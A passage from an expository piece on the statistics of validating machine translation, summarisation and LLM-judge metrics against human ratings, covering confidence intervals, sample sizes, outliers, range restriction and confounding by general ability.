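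One solution is to decide whose preferences the metric should predict and sample raters from that group. If several groups matter, researchers can report agreement with each. Another solution is to have the metric predict how opinion will split, so that the right answer in the example is 60%, and compare the prediction with the actual split. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) keeps the full distribution of human labels for this purpose and tests models separately on agreed and disputed items. Disputed items are common. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns.

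Researchers still have to work out which disagreements are legitimate. If a rater gives very different scores to the same output on two occasions, the difference is probably noise. A rater who repeats the same unusual score may have a defensible view or a persistent misunderstanding, and collecting more ratings can't show which. For English to Hindi, Almaghout and colleagues found almost no agreement between two rounds of human annotation, while Gemini's scores agreed much better with one round than the other. They suspect that one round was faulty and suggest using LLMs to flag such cases for people to check. People should make the final decision, because the same test would also have flagged the annotators who correctly rejected the Arabic translations.

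Some disagreements disappear when researchers ask raters more specific questions. Two raters may agree that one translation is more accurate and the other more fluent, but prefer different ones because they weigh these qualities differently. Popov and colleagues had their translators score accuracy and fluency separately, and found that the best systems may have overtaken the human translator on accuracy while remaining behind on fluency. A metric can be valid for each quality even if no single ranking would satisfy every reader.

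## How many models a validation needs

When a validation compares models, the sample size is the number of models, not the number of rated outputs. It is often so small that chance can strongly affect the result.

### A confidence interval for a correlation

Graham and Liu (2016), in *Achieving Accurate Conclusions in Evaluation of Automatic Machine Translation Metrics*, show how much a correlation calculated from five models can vary by chance. They simulated 10,000 translation systems whose BLEU scores had a correlation of 0.91 with human scores, then repeatedly drew five at random and recalculated the correlation. No correlation can exceed 1, so the results spread much further below 0.91 than above it.

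The standard way of calculating an interval, which comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher, removes this skew by changing the scale. If the scores are normally distributed, an observed correlation r has a standard deviation of roughly (1 − R²)/√N, where R is the true correlation and N the number of models. The spread therefore shrinks as R approaches 1. Fisher looked for a function of r whose spread doesn't depend on R. A small change in r changes the function by its slope times that amount, so a slope of 1/(1 − r²) cancels the unwanted factor. The function with this slope is

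z = ½ ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) )

The standard deviation of the Fisher-transformed correlation z is about 1/√N, or more accurately 1/√(N − 3) for small samples. The 95% interval for z is z ± 1.96/√(N − 3), and r = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1) converts its ends back into correlations.

Take an observed correlation of 0.90, for which z is 1.47. With five models the margin is 1.96/√2, or 1.39, so z could lie anywhere from 0.09 to 2.86 and the true correlation anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99. The last column below translates each interval into pairwise accuracy, which for normally distributed scores is ½ + arcsin(R)/π:

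| Models | 95% interval for the correlation | Matching pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 | 53% to 96% |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 | 71% to 93% |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 | 77% to 91% |

With five models, a metric that looks excellent could be hardly better than a coin toss at saying which of two models people prefer.

The formula assumes that the scores are roughly normal, which they are not if one model is far worse than the rest or if the models form two separate clusters. It also assumes that the models are independent and resemble those that the metric will score later. If any of these assumptions is false, the interval is usually too narrow.

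The number of models needed depends on the standard the validation must meet. Reiter classes BLEU's correlations as high from 0.85, medium from 0.70 and low below that, based on the classes used by a German institute that assesses medical treatments. The institute takes a surrogate endpoint seriously only if reliable studies put it in the upper two classes. With an observed correlation of 0.90, the lower end of the confidence interval reaches 0.70 with 14 models, 0.80 with 31 and 0.85 with 86. Higher correlations need fewer models. At 0.98, ten models give an interval from 0.91 to nearly 1, although very large differences in quality between the models can be enough to produce a correlation that high.

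### Exact tests and the advice to use five systems

For rankings there is an exact test that needs no assumption about normal scores. If a metric has nothing to do with quality, all N! possible orders of the models are equally likely. A perfect match therefore has a probability of 1/N!. A two-sided test also counts the completely reversed order, which would be just as surprising, so p is 2/N!. If the metric swaps one pair of neighbours, the test counts every order that is at least as close to perfect, and as many at the other end:

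| Models | Possible orders | p for a perfect order | p with one neighbouring pair swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.083 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.017 | 0.083 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.003 | 0.017 |

Reiter calls five systems an absolute minimum because no smaller sample can produce a statistically significant Spearman correlation, and adds that more is better. Wei repeats this minimum for Pearson, but the usual Pearson test can give a p-value below 0.05 with only three systems if r is above 0.997.

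A ranking needs at least five models to pass the test, and with only five it must match the human ranking exactly. A good metric that swaps two nearly equal models will therefore fail.

Published p-values often hide this because many programs calculate the p-value of a Spearman correlation with an approximation intended for larger samples. For a perfect ranking, the approximation gives p = 0 however few models there are. *Evaluating the IWSLT2023 Speech Translation Tasks* (Sperber, Bojar and colleagues, 2024) compares the metric chrF with human ratings under 12 conditions, each with two to eight systems. It gives p = 0.00 for each of two perfect rankings of three systems, where the exact value is 0.33, and p = 0.04 for a correlation of 0.90 over five systems, where the exact value is 0.083. The paper does warn that some of its samples were too small for significant results.

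Even a correct p-value only tests whether the true correlation could be zero, which is a weak test. Graham and Baldwin (2014), in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*, point out that almost any metric for whole documents will correlate with human judgement to some degree. Across a varied set of language models, the number of parameters would probably pass the test too, but nobody would use it to choose between two good models. To trust a metric, we need to know that its correlation is high, so the lower end of the confidence interval must be high.

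A non-significant result does not show that a metric is bad. In Shimorina's comparison of nine systems, only one of the nine metric–criterion pairs had a significant model-level correlation. With nine systems, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level, so some of the other eight pairs may well have had a moderate true correlation.

### How BLEU was validated

BLEU became the standard metric for machine translation on the strength of five systems, two of which were people. In 2002, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, compared three commercial Chinese-to-English programs with two human translators. One of the translators was a native speaker of English, and the other was a native speaker of neither language. The team calculated BLEU scores on 500 sentences from 40 news stories:

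| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Non-native translator | Native translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.053 | 0.083 | 0.093 | 0.193 | 0.257 |

Twenty people then rated the five translations of each of 50 sentences from 1 to 5. Ten were native speakers of English who judged only how readable and fluent the text was. The other ten were native speakers of Chinese living in the United States. None of the twenty was a professional translator. The English speakers' ratings put the three programs and two human translators in the same order as BLEU did. The Chinese speakers also rated Program 3 slightly better than Program 2, but their ratings did not distinguish between the two human translators.

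A perfect ranking of five has an exact p-value of 0.017, so BLEU's result was unlikely to be pure luck. But it depended partly on the easy distinction between human and machine translations. A metric that could make only this distinction, and ranked at random within each group, would get all five right one time in 12. Without the two human translators, only three programs remain, too few to rule out luck.

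To check whether the differences in BLEU were reliable, Papineni and colleagues divided the 500 sentences into 20 blocks and scored each block separately. Even the small gap between Programs 2 and 3 was highly significant. BLEU would therefore probably rank the same five systems in the same order on other news sentences, but this test can't show whether it would agree with people about a sixth system.

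Later contests supplied more systems, and the agreement varied widely from year to year. Besides the swings for English to German already mentioned, Reiter's review lists correlations for German to English that range from 0.12 in 2008 to 0.90 in 2013. Small samples could explain much of this variation. If the true correlation were 0.5 every year and each contest had ten systems, about 95% of the observed correlations would lie between −0.19 and 0.86. Most of the 20 correlations that Reiter lists for the two directions fall within that range. But chance is a poor explanation for the German to English results from 2013 to 2016, when all four correlations were above 0.8.

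### Recent validations with four, five and eight models

Small samples are still common. The table gives Fisher intervals for three recent studies. The Llama 2 study reports thousands of correlations, so its row uses 0.90 as an example.

| Study | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat models, 2025 | 4 | 0.90 (example) | −0.45 to 1.00 |
| Interpretations of interviews, 2026 | 5 | 0.63 | −0.57 to 0.97 |
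| Interpretations of interviews, 2026 | 5 | 0.67 | −0.52 to 0.98 |
| Misuse of memory: leakage, 2026 | 8 | −0.896 | −0.98 to −0.52 |
| Misuse of memory: sycophancy, 2026 | 8 | −0.884 | −0.98 to −0.48 |

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) collected a very large number of ratings on very few models for *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*. More than 2,000 annotators compared four Llama 2 chat models with GPT-3.5 on over 13,000 dialogues. The team then correlated 160 benchmark scores with 55 human scores, giving 8,800 correlations, each based on four data points. They conclude that most benchmarks correlate strongly with human evaluations.

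With four models, no rank correlation can be significant in a two-sided test. If the benchmarks had nothing to do with human preferences, about 370 of the 8,800 pairs of scores would still give the models exactly the same order by chance. The models are also four sizes of one design, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, so any two scores that improve with size will correlate strongly whether or not they measure related abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues found that three dimensions account for the whole table of correlations, but any four models would give at most three, because only three of the four scores in a row can vary freely once we subtract the row's average. The team cautions that the sample is small and that its predictions may not carry over to other models.

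In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked whether an LLM judge could help researchers choose a model for interpreting interviews. They had five models write one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers, and trained evaluators rated 12 sentences from each model. Across the five models, the judge's coherence score had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the human ratings for accuracy and 0.67 with those for preserving nuance. Neither correlation was statistically significant, and their approximate confidence intervals run from clearly negative to almost perfect.

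Han and colleagues conclude only that such judges are better for eliminating weak models than for choosing the best one. Their evidence is that the judge and the human evaluators ranked the same two models at the bottom. A judge that ranked five models at random would pick the same bottom two one time in ten, so even this conclusion needs more models to support it.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the study with eight models, provides the best evidence of the three. It tests whether assistants misuse what they remember about a user, either by letting irrelevant memories leak into an answer or by agreeing with the user's stored beliefs. The study collected 150 ratings from six annotators, used them to rank the eight models, and correlated the result with the failure rates assigned by an LLM judge. The correlations are negative because a better model fails less often.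 They are presumably Pearson, since Spearman cannot take either reported value for eight models without ties.

Both intervals are well away from zero, so the metric is very probably related to human preference. But they don't exclude a correlation as weak as −0.5, which corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 67%. The two results are also only partly independent, because they come from the same eight models and the two failure rates had a correlation of 0.76 across all 18 models on the benchmark. Eight models are too few to establish Pulipaka and colleagues' claim that the metric is a reliable proxy for human judgement.

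### Testing whether one metric is better than another

Developers of a new metric usually want to show that it beats an old one. Graham and Baldwin explain why it isn't enough to test each metric's correlation against zero and find that only the new one is significant. With ten models, a correlation of 0.64 is significant and one of 0.62 is not, though the difference between them is trivial. Comparing two separate confidence intervals is also wrong, because both metrics scored the same models, so an unusual sample affects both correlations.

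Graham and Baldwin recommend the *Williams test*, which takes this overlap into account. Let r₁ and r₂ be the two metrics' correlations with the human scores, and r₁₂ their correlation with each other. Then

t = (r₁ − r₂) × √( (N − 1)(1 + r₁₂) / [ 2K(N − 1)/(N − 3) + ¼(r₁ + r₂)²(1 − r₁₂)³ ] )

K = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂

and we compare t with the t-distribution with N − 3 degrees of freedom. Suppose that over 12 models the new metric has a correlation of 0.95 with people and the old one 0.85. The result depends heavily on how similar the two metrics are:

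| Correlation between the metrics | t | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.65 | 0.07 |
| 0.90 | 2.13 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 3.59 | 0.003 |

If two metrics are very similar, they make mostly the same mistakes, so a different sample of models would raise or lower both correlations together, and the difference between the correlations is more stable. Graham and Baldwin therefore warn against ranking metrics by how many others they significantly beat, since a metric that resembles many others would have an unfair advantage. With five models instead of 12, the middle row's p-value would be 0.21.

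By this test, only 34% of the metrics in the 2012 WMT contest were significantly better than BLEU for a given language pair, and none was significantly better for every pair. The share of metric pairs that differed significantly ranged from 3% for Czech-to-English to 82% for English-to-French. For Spanish-to-English, TerrorCat had the highest correlation, at 0.97, but was not significantly better than the next four metrics.

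Graham and Liu found that WMT's reports made the differences look more certain than they were. In 2014, nine metrics for Czech to English had intervals that extended above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. The main problem was that the organisers resampled the human ratings but kept the systems fixed, so the intervals covered only the noise in the ratings. For one metric with a correlation of 0.883 over 15 systems, WMT's interval extended 0.006 below the estimate, while Fisher's interval extended 0.206 below it.

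For German to English in 2015, treating non-overlapping intervals as significant differences would have produced 91 differences that a proper test did not confirm. Graham and Liu could establish a difference in only one of the 21 pairs formed by the seven best metrics. They attribute this to the small number of systems, which ranged from 5 to 22 in the four contests they examined, and consider even 22 too few for a precise estimate.

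### Ten thousand artificial systems

Their remedy, *hybrid super-sampling*, creates new systems by mixing the outputs of real ones. A program picks two systems and, for each sentence in the test set, takes the translation from one or the other. The hybrid needs no new human ratings because its human score is the average of the ratings its sentences already have. Five systems and a test set of 3,000 sentences allow 10 × 2³⁰⁰⁰ hybrids.

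Graham and Liu built 10,000 hybrids from the 12 Spanish-to-English systems of 2012. None of the 15 metrics was significantly better than the next one down when tested on the original 12 systems, but all but one pair of metrics differed significantly when tested on the hybrids, and ten metrics changed rank. They repeated this with ten different sets of hybrids and got the same ranking every time.

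This precision is misleading, because all the hybrids are made from the same 12 systems. If each sentence is equally likely to come from either parent, a hybrid's scores will be close to the midpoint between its parents' scores. The 10,000 hybrids therefore cluster around just 66 midpoints, one for each pair of systems. Write xᵢ and yᵢ for the human and metric scores of system i, measured from their averages. Then, for a metric that averages sentence scores,

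Σ (xᵢ + xⱼ)(yᵢ + yⱼ) = (N − 2) Σ xᵢyᵢ

where the left-hand sum runs over all pairs of systems. Both variances grow by the same factor of N − 2, which cancels in Pearson's formula, so the correlation over the 66 midpoints is exactly the correlation over the 12 systems. Graham and Liu's results fit this closely. TerrorCat went from 0.971 to 0.960 and BLEU from 0.741 to 0.744, and no metric moved by more than 0.05. The small changes probably come from the random choice of sentences, which adds a little item-level agreement to the result.

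If a metric unfairly favours one of the 12 systems, every hybrid with that parent inherits about half of the bias. Ten new sets of hybrids will inherit it too, so their identical rankings do not confirm each other independently. Super-sampling can show precisely which metric agrees best with people about these 12 systems and mixtures of them, but it does not make it any more certain that the same metric would be best for 12 other systems.

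### Why variants of one model count for less

Real models can also be near-copies of each other. Suppose a study of five models finds a correlation of 0.90, and the researchers then add an almost identical variant of each model. The correlation stays at 0.90 because each new point lies on top of an old one. But the interval from Fisher's formula shrinks from 0.09–0.99 to 0.62–0.98 because the number of models has doubled, even though the researchers have learned almost nothing.

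Most variants are not exact copies. Two sizes of the same model, or two versions released a few months apart, usually share training data and style, so a metric that overrates one will often overrate the other. Survey researchers have a formula for such clusters that can serve as a rough guide here:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)c)

where m is the number of models per family and c is the correlation between members of the same family, from 0 for unrelated models to 1 for copies. With 12 models in four families of three and a c of 0.8, the effective number is 4.6. For an observed correlation of 0.90, the interval widens from 0.67–0.97 to one that includes zero. Researchers seldom know c, but they can at least repeat the analysis with one model from each family and see how much the result depends on the others.

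### Resampling both models and items

Bootstrapping gives an interval without assuming normal scores. It treats the study's own data as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from it. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) sets out a version for a table of scores with one row per model and one column per input:

1. Draw N models at random from the N in the study, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
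2. Draw the same number of inputs as in the study, also with replacement.
3. Fill a new table with the human and metric scores for these models and inputs, and calculate the correlation.
4. Repeat many times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Leaving out one of the first two steps changes what the interval measures. If we resample only the inputs, the interval estimates how well the metric would agree with people about these same models on new inputs. This is enough for a team choosing among the models in its study. If we resample only the models, the interval covers new models on the same inputs. To claim that the metric works in general, we need to resample both inputs and models.

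For summarisation metrics, the choice of models mattered most. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, a 2022 follow-up, tried to narrow the confidence intervals by using the metrics to score every summary in the test set, not just those that people had rated. On two collections of summaries, this narrowed the intervals by 14% and 12% when both models and inputs were resampled, but by just 1% and 6% when only the models were.

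The same procedure can compare two metrics. In each round, we calculate both correlations from the same new table and record the difference. If the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero, one metric is significantly better. When the study includes several variants of a model, we should draw whole families instead of single models, so that near-copies enter or leave the sample together.

Bootstrapping cannot make up for a lack of models. A sample of five drawn with replacement from five models contains only 3.4 different models on average. Nearly 10% of such samples contain just two, and two points lie on a straight line, so the correlation is 1 or −1 regardless of the metric's quality.

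## How the choice of models changes the correlation

The correlation between a metric and human ratings depends on which models a study includes and how many. Researchers can raise the correlation by adding a few weak models, or lower it by keeping only the best ones, without changing the metric.

### Range restriction

*Range restriction* is the fall in a correlation when the models compared are close in quality. Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.90 with human ratings across a wide range of models. The square of the correlation, 0.81, is the share of the variance in the human ratings that a straight line through the metric scores accounts for. The remaining 0.19 is error. Now keep only a group of models whose metric scores have 0.3 times the original spread (standard deviation). If the line and the error variance stay the same, the part that the line accounts for shrinks to 0.3² ×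 0.81, or 0.073, while the error is still 0.19. The metric now accounts for only 28% of the variance, and the correlation is √0.28, or 0.53. In general,

r(narrow) = u r / √(1 − r² + u² r²)

where r is the correlation over all models, and u is the spread of metric scores in the narrow group divided by the spread over all models. The last column below assumes normally distributed scores:

| u | Correlation | Pairwise accuracy |
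|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 76% |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 56% |

The metric's errors are the same size in every row. Only the differences between the models shrink.

If researchers choose the models by their human ratings, for example by taking the ten that people liked best, u is instead the ratio of the spreads of the human ratings. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* calls selection on the test score direct, and selection on some third variable that correlates with it indirect. Keeping only the models released this year would be indirect selection, for which the formula above is an approximation. Even for direct selection, the formula assumes a straight-line relationship and errors of equal size across the whole range. According to *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*,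 corrected correlations are usually less biased than uncorrected ones even when these assumptions fail.

Psychologists know the problem from selection tests, because researchers can compare test scores with later results only for the applicants who passed. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an exam's value for selection by how well it predicts the order of merit among the people selected. Users of AI metrics are more likely to make the opposite mistake. They read that a metric has a correlation of 0.90 over all kinds of models, then use it to choose between two good ones, although the relevant figure for that choice is 0.53.

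### How one very bad model can create a high correlation

In this invented example, people and a metric have both scored six models from 0 to 100:

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mean | 70 | 71 | 72 | 73 | 74 | 40 |
| Metric score | 53 | 50 | 52 | 54 | 51 | 20 |

Over the first five models, the Pearson correlation is exactly 0 and the metric orders five of the ten pairs correctly. Adding model F raises the correlation to 0.99, but this shows only that the metric can distinguish a terrible model from the others. Fisher's formula gives a 95% interval that starts at 0.89, because it wrongly assumes normal scores. Rank-based measures rise less, Spearman from 0 to 0.43 and pairwise accuracy from 50% to 67%.

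Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found that such outliers had inflated many of the correlations from the 2019 WMT contest. They proposed a rule for finding them:

1. Take the median of the systems' human scores.
2. Calculate each system's distance from the median, take the median of those distances and multiply it by 1.483. The result is the *median absolute deviation* (MAD), and the multiplier makes it match the standard deviation for normally distributed scores.
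3. Remove any system more than 2.5 MADs from the median.

In the example, the median is 71.5 and the MAD is 2.2, so F is about 14 MADs below the median. The more familiar rule of removing anything more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean would have kept F, because F inflates the standard deviation. In a set of six models, none can be more than 2.04 standard deviations from the mean. Mathur and colleagues apply their rule only to the human scores. A model that people and the metric score very differently may reveal an error in the metric, so it should stay in.

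These are some of their correlations before and after removing outliers:

| Language pair | Systems | BLEU | YiSi-1 | YiSi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 22 → 20 | 0.97 → 0.81 | 0.99 → 0.92 | 0.92 → −0.01 |
| English to Kazakh | 11 → 9 | 0.85 → 0.58 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.34 → 0.69 |
| English to Finnish | 12 → 11 | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.70 → 0.48 |
| Gujarati to English | 11 → 10 | 0.83 → 0.97 | 0.92 → 1.00 | −0.57 → 0.82 |

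For English to German, range restriction can explain the fall for BLEU and YiSi-1. BLEU's correlation would fall from 0.97 to 0.81 under the formula above if removing the two outliers cut the spread of the human scores to about 35% of its original value. YiSi-1's fall implies about 33%, and the three other reference-based metrics in the study imply similar figures. These metrics may therefore have been no less accurate on the remaining 20 systems than on all 22.

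The correlation for YiSi-2, which compares the translation with the source text instead of a reference, fell from 0.92 to zero. With the same ratio, it should have fallen only to about 0.6. Nearly all its apparent agreement with people came from giving one very bad system a low score.

Removing an outlier can also raise a correlation. Most metrics scored one bad Gujarati-to-English system too high, and removing that system raises BLEU's correlation with human judgements from 0.83 to 0.97. Anyone checking whether a metric can detect bad systems needs the correlation that includes it. Mathur and colleagues therefore say that reporting only the correlation without outliers is not ideal.

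WMT has since left out some outliers itself. In 2024, Freitag and colleagues removed a system called MSLC from their correlations because it scored far below the rest in every language pair. For English to German, its average error penalty was 13.5 points, compared with 5.1 for the next-worst system.

In *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization*, Yari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) applied nearly the same rule to single outputs. They compared automatic metrics with human ratings in six Indian languages and concluded that outliers significantly affect agreement. In the study's 2025 preprint, a cutoff of 3.5 MADs removed 83 of 2,571 summaries from the faithfulness ratings, and the correlation of LASER, a metric that compares sentence meanings, rose by 79%. Over all criteria, the correlation of SacreBLEU, a standard version of BLEU,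 fell by 12.5%.

These percentages make the effect look larger than it was. LASER's correlation rose from 0.048 to 0.086 and SacreBLEU's fell from 0.096 to 0.084, so both metrics barely correlated with human judgements, with or without the outliers. The correlations of the better metrics changed little. For DeepSeek-V3, an LLM judge and the best metric overall, the correlation fell from 0.290 to 0.276. One extreme output among thousands has much less influence than one extreme system among 12. The study had only three models for each task, too few to test how outliers affect model-level agreement.

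### Pairs of models with nearly equal scores

Removing outliers still leaves many pairs of models that are easy to tell apart. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, the 2022 study by Deutsch, Dror and Roth, instead kept only the pairs that a metric scores almost equally. The team surveyed recent papers on summarisation and found that new systems beat earlier ones by an average of 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary. They then calculated Kendall's coefficient for pairs of systems no more than 0.5 points apart:

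| Collection of ratings | Systems | All pairs | Pairs within 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 16 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| REALSumm | 25 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

A coefficient of 0.08 means ROUGE-1 and people agreed on 54% of the pairs. BERTScore also did worse on close pairs. On SummEval its coefficient was 0.77 over all pairs and 0.42 over the closest fifth.

The estimates for close pairs are rough. SummEval's 16 systems make 120 pairs, and only about 24 of those are within 0.5 points of each other, so the 54% could easily be 20 percentage points too high or too low. Deutsch and his coauthors add that there may not be enough human ratings to order such similar systems correctly, in which case rater noise would make even a perfect metric look bad.

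We should expect a very low figure even from a good metric. Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.90 with people over models whose metric scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. When two models are 5 points apart, the metric has a 93% chance of picking the one people prefer, but when they are 0.5 points apart, the chance is only 56%. The result for ROUGE is therefore weak evidence that ROUGE is a bad metric, but much better evidence that a half-point gain on ROUGE-1 is almost no help in predicting whether people would prefer the new system. The study suggests that many small gains probably still add up to a real improvement in the long run, even if some of them are illusory.

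### How large a difference in score must be

Mathur and colleagues compared BLEU differences with human judgements for 1,362 pairs of systems from the 2019 contest. When BLEU showed a statistically significant lead of up to 3 points, people saw no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. For leads of 3 to 5 points, they saw none in about a quarter. When the BLEU difference was not significant, people still found one system significantly better in half of the pairs. Checking a result with a second metric gives limited protection, because more than half of the errors made by any of the five metrics tested were made by all five.

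For WMT24, Freitag and colleagues estimated a minimum difference for each metric:

1. For each pair of systems, they tested whether the human scores differed significantly (p < 0.05 in a paired t-test).
2. They recorded the difference between the two systems' metric scores.
3. They fitted a curve that estimates the probability of a significant human difference from the metric difference. Their method, *isotonic regression*, assumes only that the probability never falls as the metric difference grows.
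4. They found the smallest metric difference at which the probability reaches 80%.

The last column below gives the difference that a metric needs for an 80% chance of being significant by its own scores:

| Metric | English to German | English to Spanish | Japanese to Chinese | By its own scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 5.4 | 11 | 1.4 | 0.89–0.97 |
| chrF | 3.0 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 0.77–0.89 |
| COMET-22 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.021 | 0.0043–0.0055 |

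A lead of one BLEU point is usually statistically significant, but for English to German the lead must exceed five points before people are likely to see a significant difference. A significant lead in BLEU means that the same system would probably also score higher on similar texts, but the lead may not matter to readers.

BLEU's thresholds are not reliable enough to use as a rule. Freitag and colleagues repeated the procedure leaving out one system at a time, and checked what share of the system pairs above the threshold had a significant difference in human ratings. That share ranged from 0% to 100% for BLEU in English to Spanish, but was never below 50% for COMET-22. The thresholds also depend on how many translations people rated, since smaller differences become significant with more ratings. And because the t-test is two-sided, a large metric difference predicts only that people will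 see some difference, not which system they will prefer.

An easier standard gives a lower threshold. Freitag and colleagues cite another 2024 study by Kocmi and others in which a lead of 2.34 BLEU points was enough to match human judgements of the better system 80% of the time, whether or not the difference in human scores was significant. Freitag and colleagues stress that none of these figures can replace a significance test or a proper human evaluation.

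### Confounding by general ability

Models that are better at one task tend to be better at almost all others, so two scores can agree across models without measuring the same thing. Suppose a team builds a metric for how tactful a chatbot is, but its scores reflect only general ability. People's ratings of tact also rise with ability, because more capable models understand the situation better. If the metric and the ratings each have a correlation of 0.9 with ability and are otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The metric would pass most validation studies, but it would be useless for finding the more tactful of two equally capable models.

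*Partial correlation* tests for this by removing the part of each score that ability predicts:

partial r = (r(mh) − r(ma) r(ha)) / √( (1 − r(ma)²)(1 − r(ha)²) )

Here m is the metric, h is the human ratings, and a is a measure of ability, such as the average score on unrelated benchmarks. In the example, the numerator is 0.81 − 0.81, so the partial correlation is 0. If the metric's correlation with the ratings were 0.90 instead of 0.81, the partial correlation would be 0.09/0.19, or 0.47. That would be evidence that the metric measures something beyond ability, but with 12 models the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.84. Excluding zero would take at least 19 models.

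A positive partial correlation can be misleading if the measure of ability is imperfect. Suppose the benchmark average, the metric and the ratings each have a correlation of 0.9 with true ability. Each pair then has a correlation of 0.81, and the partial correlation between the metric and the ratings is 0.45, even though they share nothing but ability. Controlling for ability can also remove too much of the correlation. Translating accurately is a large part of a translation model's ability, so a metric for accuracy should lose much of its correlation with the ratings.

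Another test is to compare only models of similar ability. If agreement remains high, ability can't be the main explanation. If it disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because range restriction lowers the correlation of a valid metric too. Interpretation is easier when the models are equally able but differ widely in the quality being measured, such as tactful and blunt versions of the same chatbot.

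Pulipaka and colleagues did not rule out this kind of confounding in their study of memory misuse in eight models. They say that higher human ratings should go with lower failure rates because better models do well on both, but general ability alone could produce that pattern. GPT-5.2 had the highest human ratings and the lowest failure rates, while weaker performers such as Grok-4 failed far more often. Eight models are too few to tell whether general ability explains the pattern, since a partial correlation controlling for it would have to exceed about 0.75 to be distinguishable from zero.

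Matching models by size does not remove every confounder. *RECOM* (2026), a study of answers to questions from Reddit, used LLM judges to compare five models with 7 to 10 billion parameters. The models' faithfulness scores were almost the same. Their relevance scores differed more, but the models with longer answers scored higher, so length may be a confounder.

For single outputs, the difficulty of the input can affect the correlation in the same way as model ability, as the source-only sentinel showed. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026), a study of question answering from retrieved documents, covered only one system, so the researchers could not check whether their metrics partly measured difficulty.

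### Low agreement among strong systems

WMT's 2019 results caused concern because the metrics seemed to fail on the best systems. For seven of 18 language pairs, the correlations fell towards zero or below it as the organisers narrowed the comparison to the top four systems. Mathur and colleagues doubted that high quality was the cause, so they calculated the correlation for each group of four consecutively ranked systems, from the worst four to the best. For German to English, BLEU had a correlation of 1 with the human scores for the systems ranked 2 to 5 and −1 for the top four, although the two groups share three systems. Across language pairs, they found no consistent relationship between the systems' quality and the correlation. Four systems are too few to estimate the correlation reliably. Even if the true correlation among strong systems were 0.53, about 95% of samples of four would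 give a value between −0.88 and 0.99.

For single translations, there is evidence that metrics do better on good output than on bad. Fomicheva and Specia (2019), in *Taking MT Evaluation Metrics to Extremes*, divided 3,360 translations into English from the 2016 WMT contest into a better and a worse half by human score:

| Metric | Worse half | Better half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meteor | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
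| BLEU | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

The correlation in each half is below the overall figure, as expected from range restriction, but it is much lower for the bad translations. The correlation for good translations is higher partly because some match the reference exactly, and these are easy to score correctly. Without them, Meteor's correlation for good translations falls from 0.51 to 0.42, still well above the 0.31 for bad ones. Fomicheva and Specia suggest that bad translations share too few words with the reference for the metric to score them reliably. People also find bad translations harder to judge. Two raters' scores for the same translation differed by 34 points on average if its mean score was below 50, and by 24 points otherwise.

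These results concern older metrics and single outputs, so they don't prove that today's metrics rank strong models well. They do show that a lower correlation among good systems doesn't by itself mean the metric is at fault. A fairer test compares the correlation with the one the range restriction formula predicts. If a metric's correlation is 0.90 across all systems and 0.45 among strong systems whose scores have 0.3 times the spread, it is doing about as well as we could expect. If the correlation were only 0.10 over 30 strong systems, the metric would probably be making larger errors on them. Researchers can also measure those errors directly, in points on the human scale, since range restriction does not affect their size.

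Knowing that a low correlation is not caused by the metric does little to help someone choose between two strong systems. If the metric's errors are larger than the difference between the systems, that person needs human ratings.

### Which models suit which use

A validation study should include the kinds of models that the metric will have to compare:

| Use of the metric | Models for the study |
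|---|---|
| Detecting failed training runs or broken systems | The full range, including very bad models |
| Ranking the leading systems | Many strong models from different developers, without outliers |
| Choosing between versions of one model | Versions of that model with score differences of the usual size |
| Following progress over several years | Models from the whole period |
| Measuring one specific quality | Models of similar ability that differ in that quality |

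Testing a metric on close variants of one model adds little evidence that it works in general, but those variants are the right sample for a developer who only wants to compare them. Validation studies of leading systems go out of date fastest because models keep improving.

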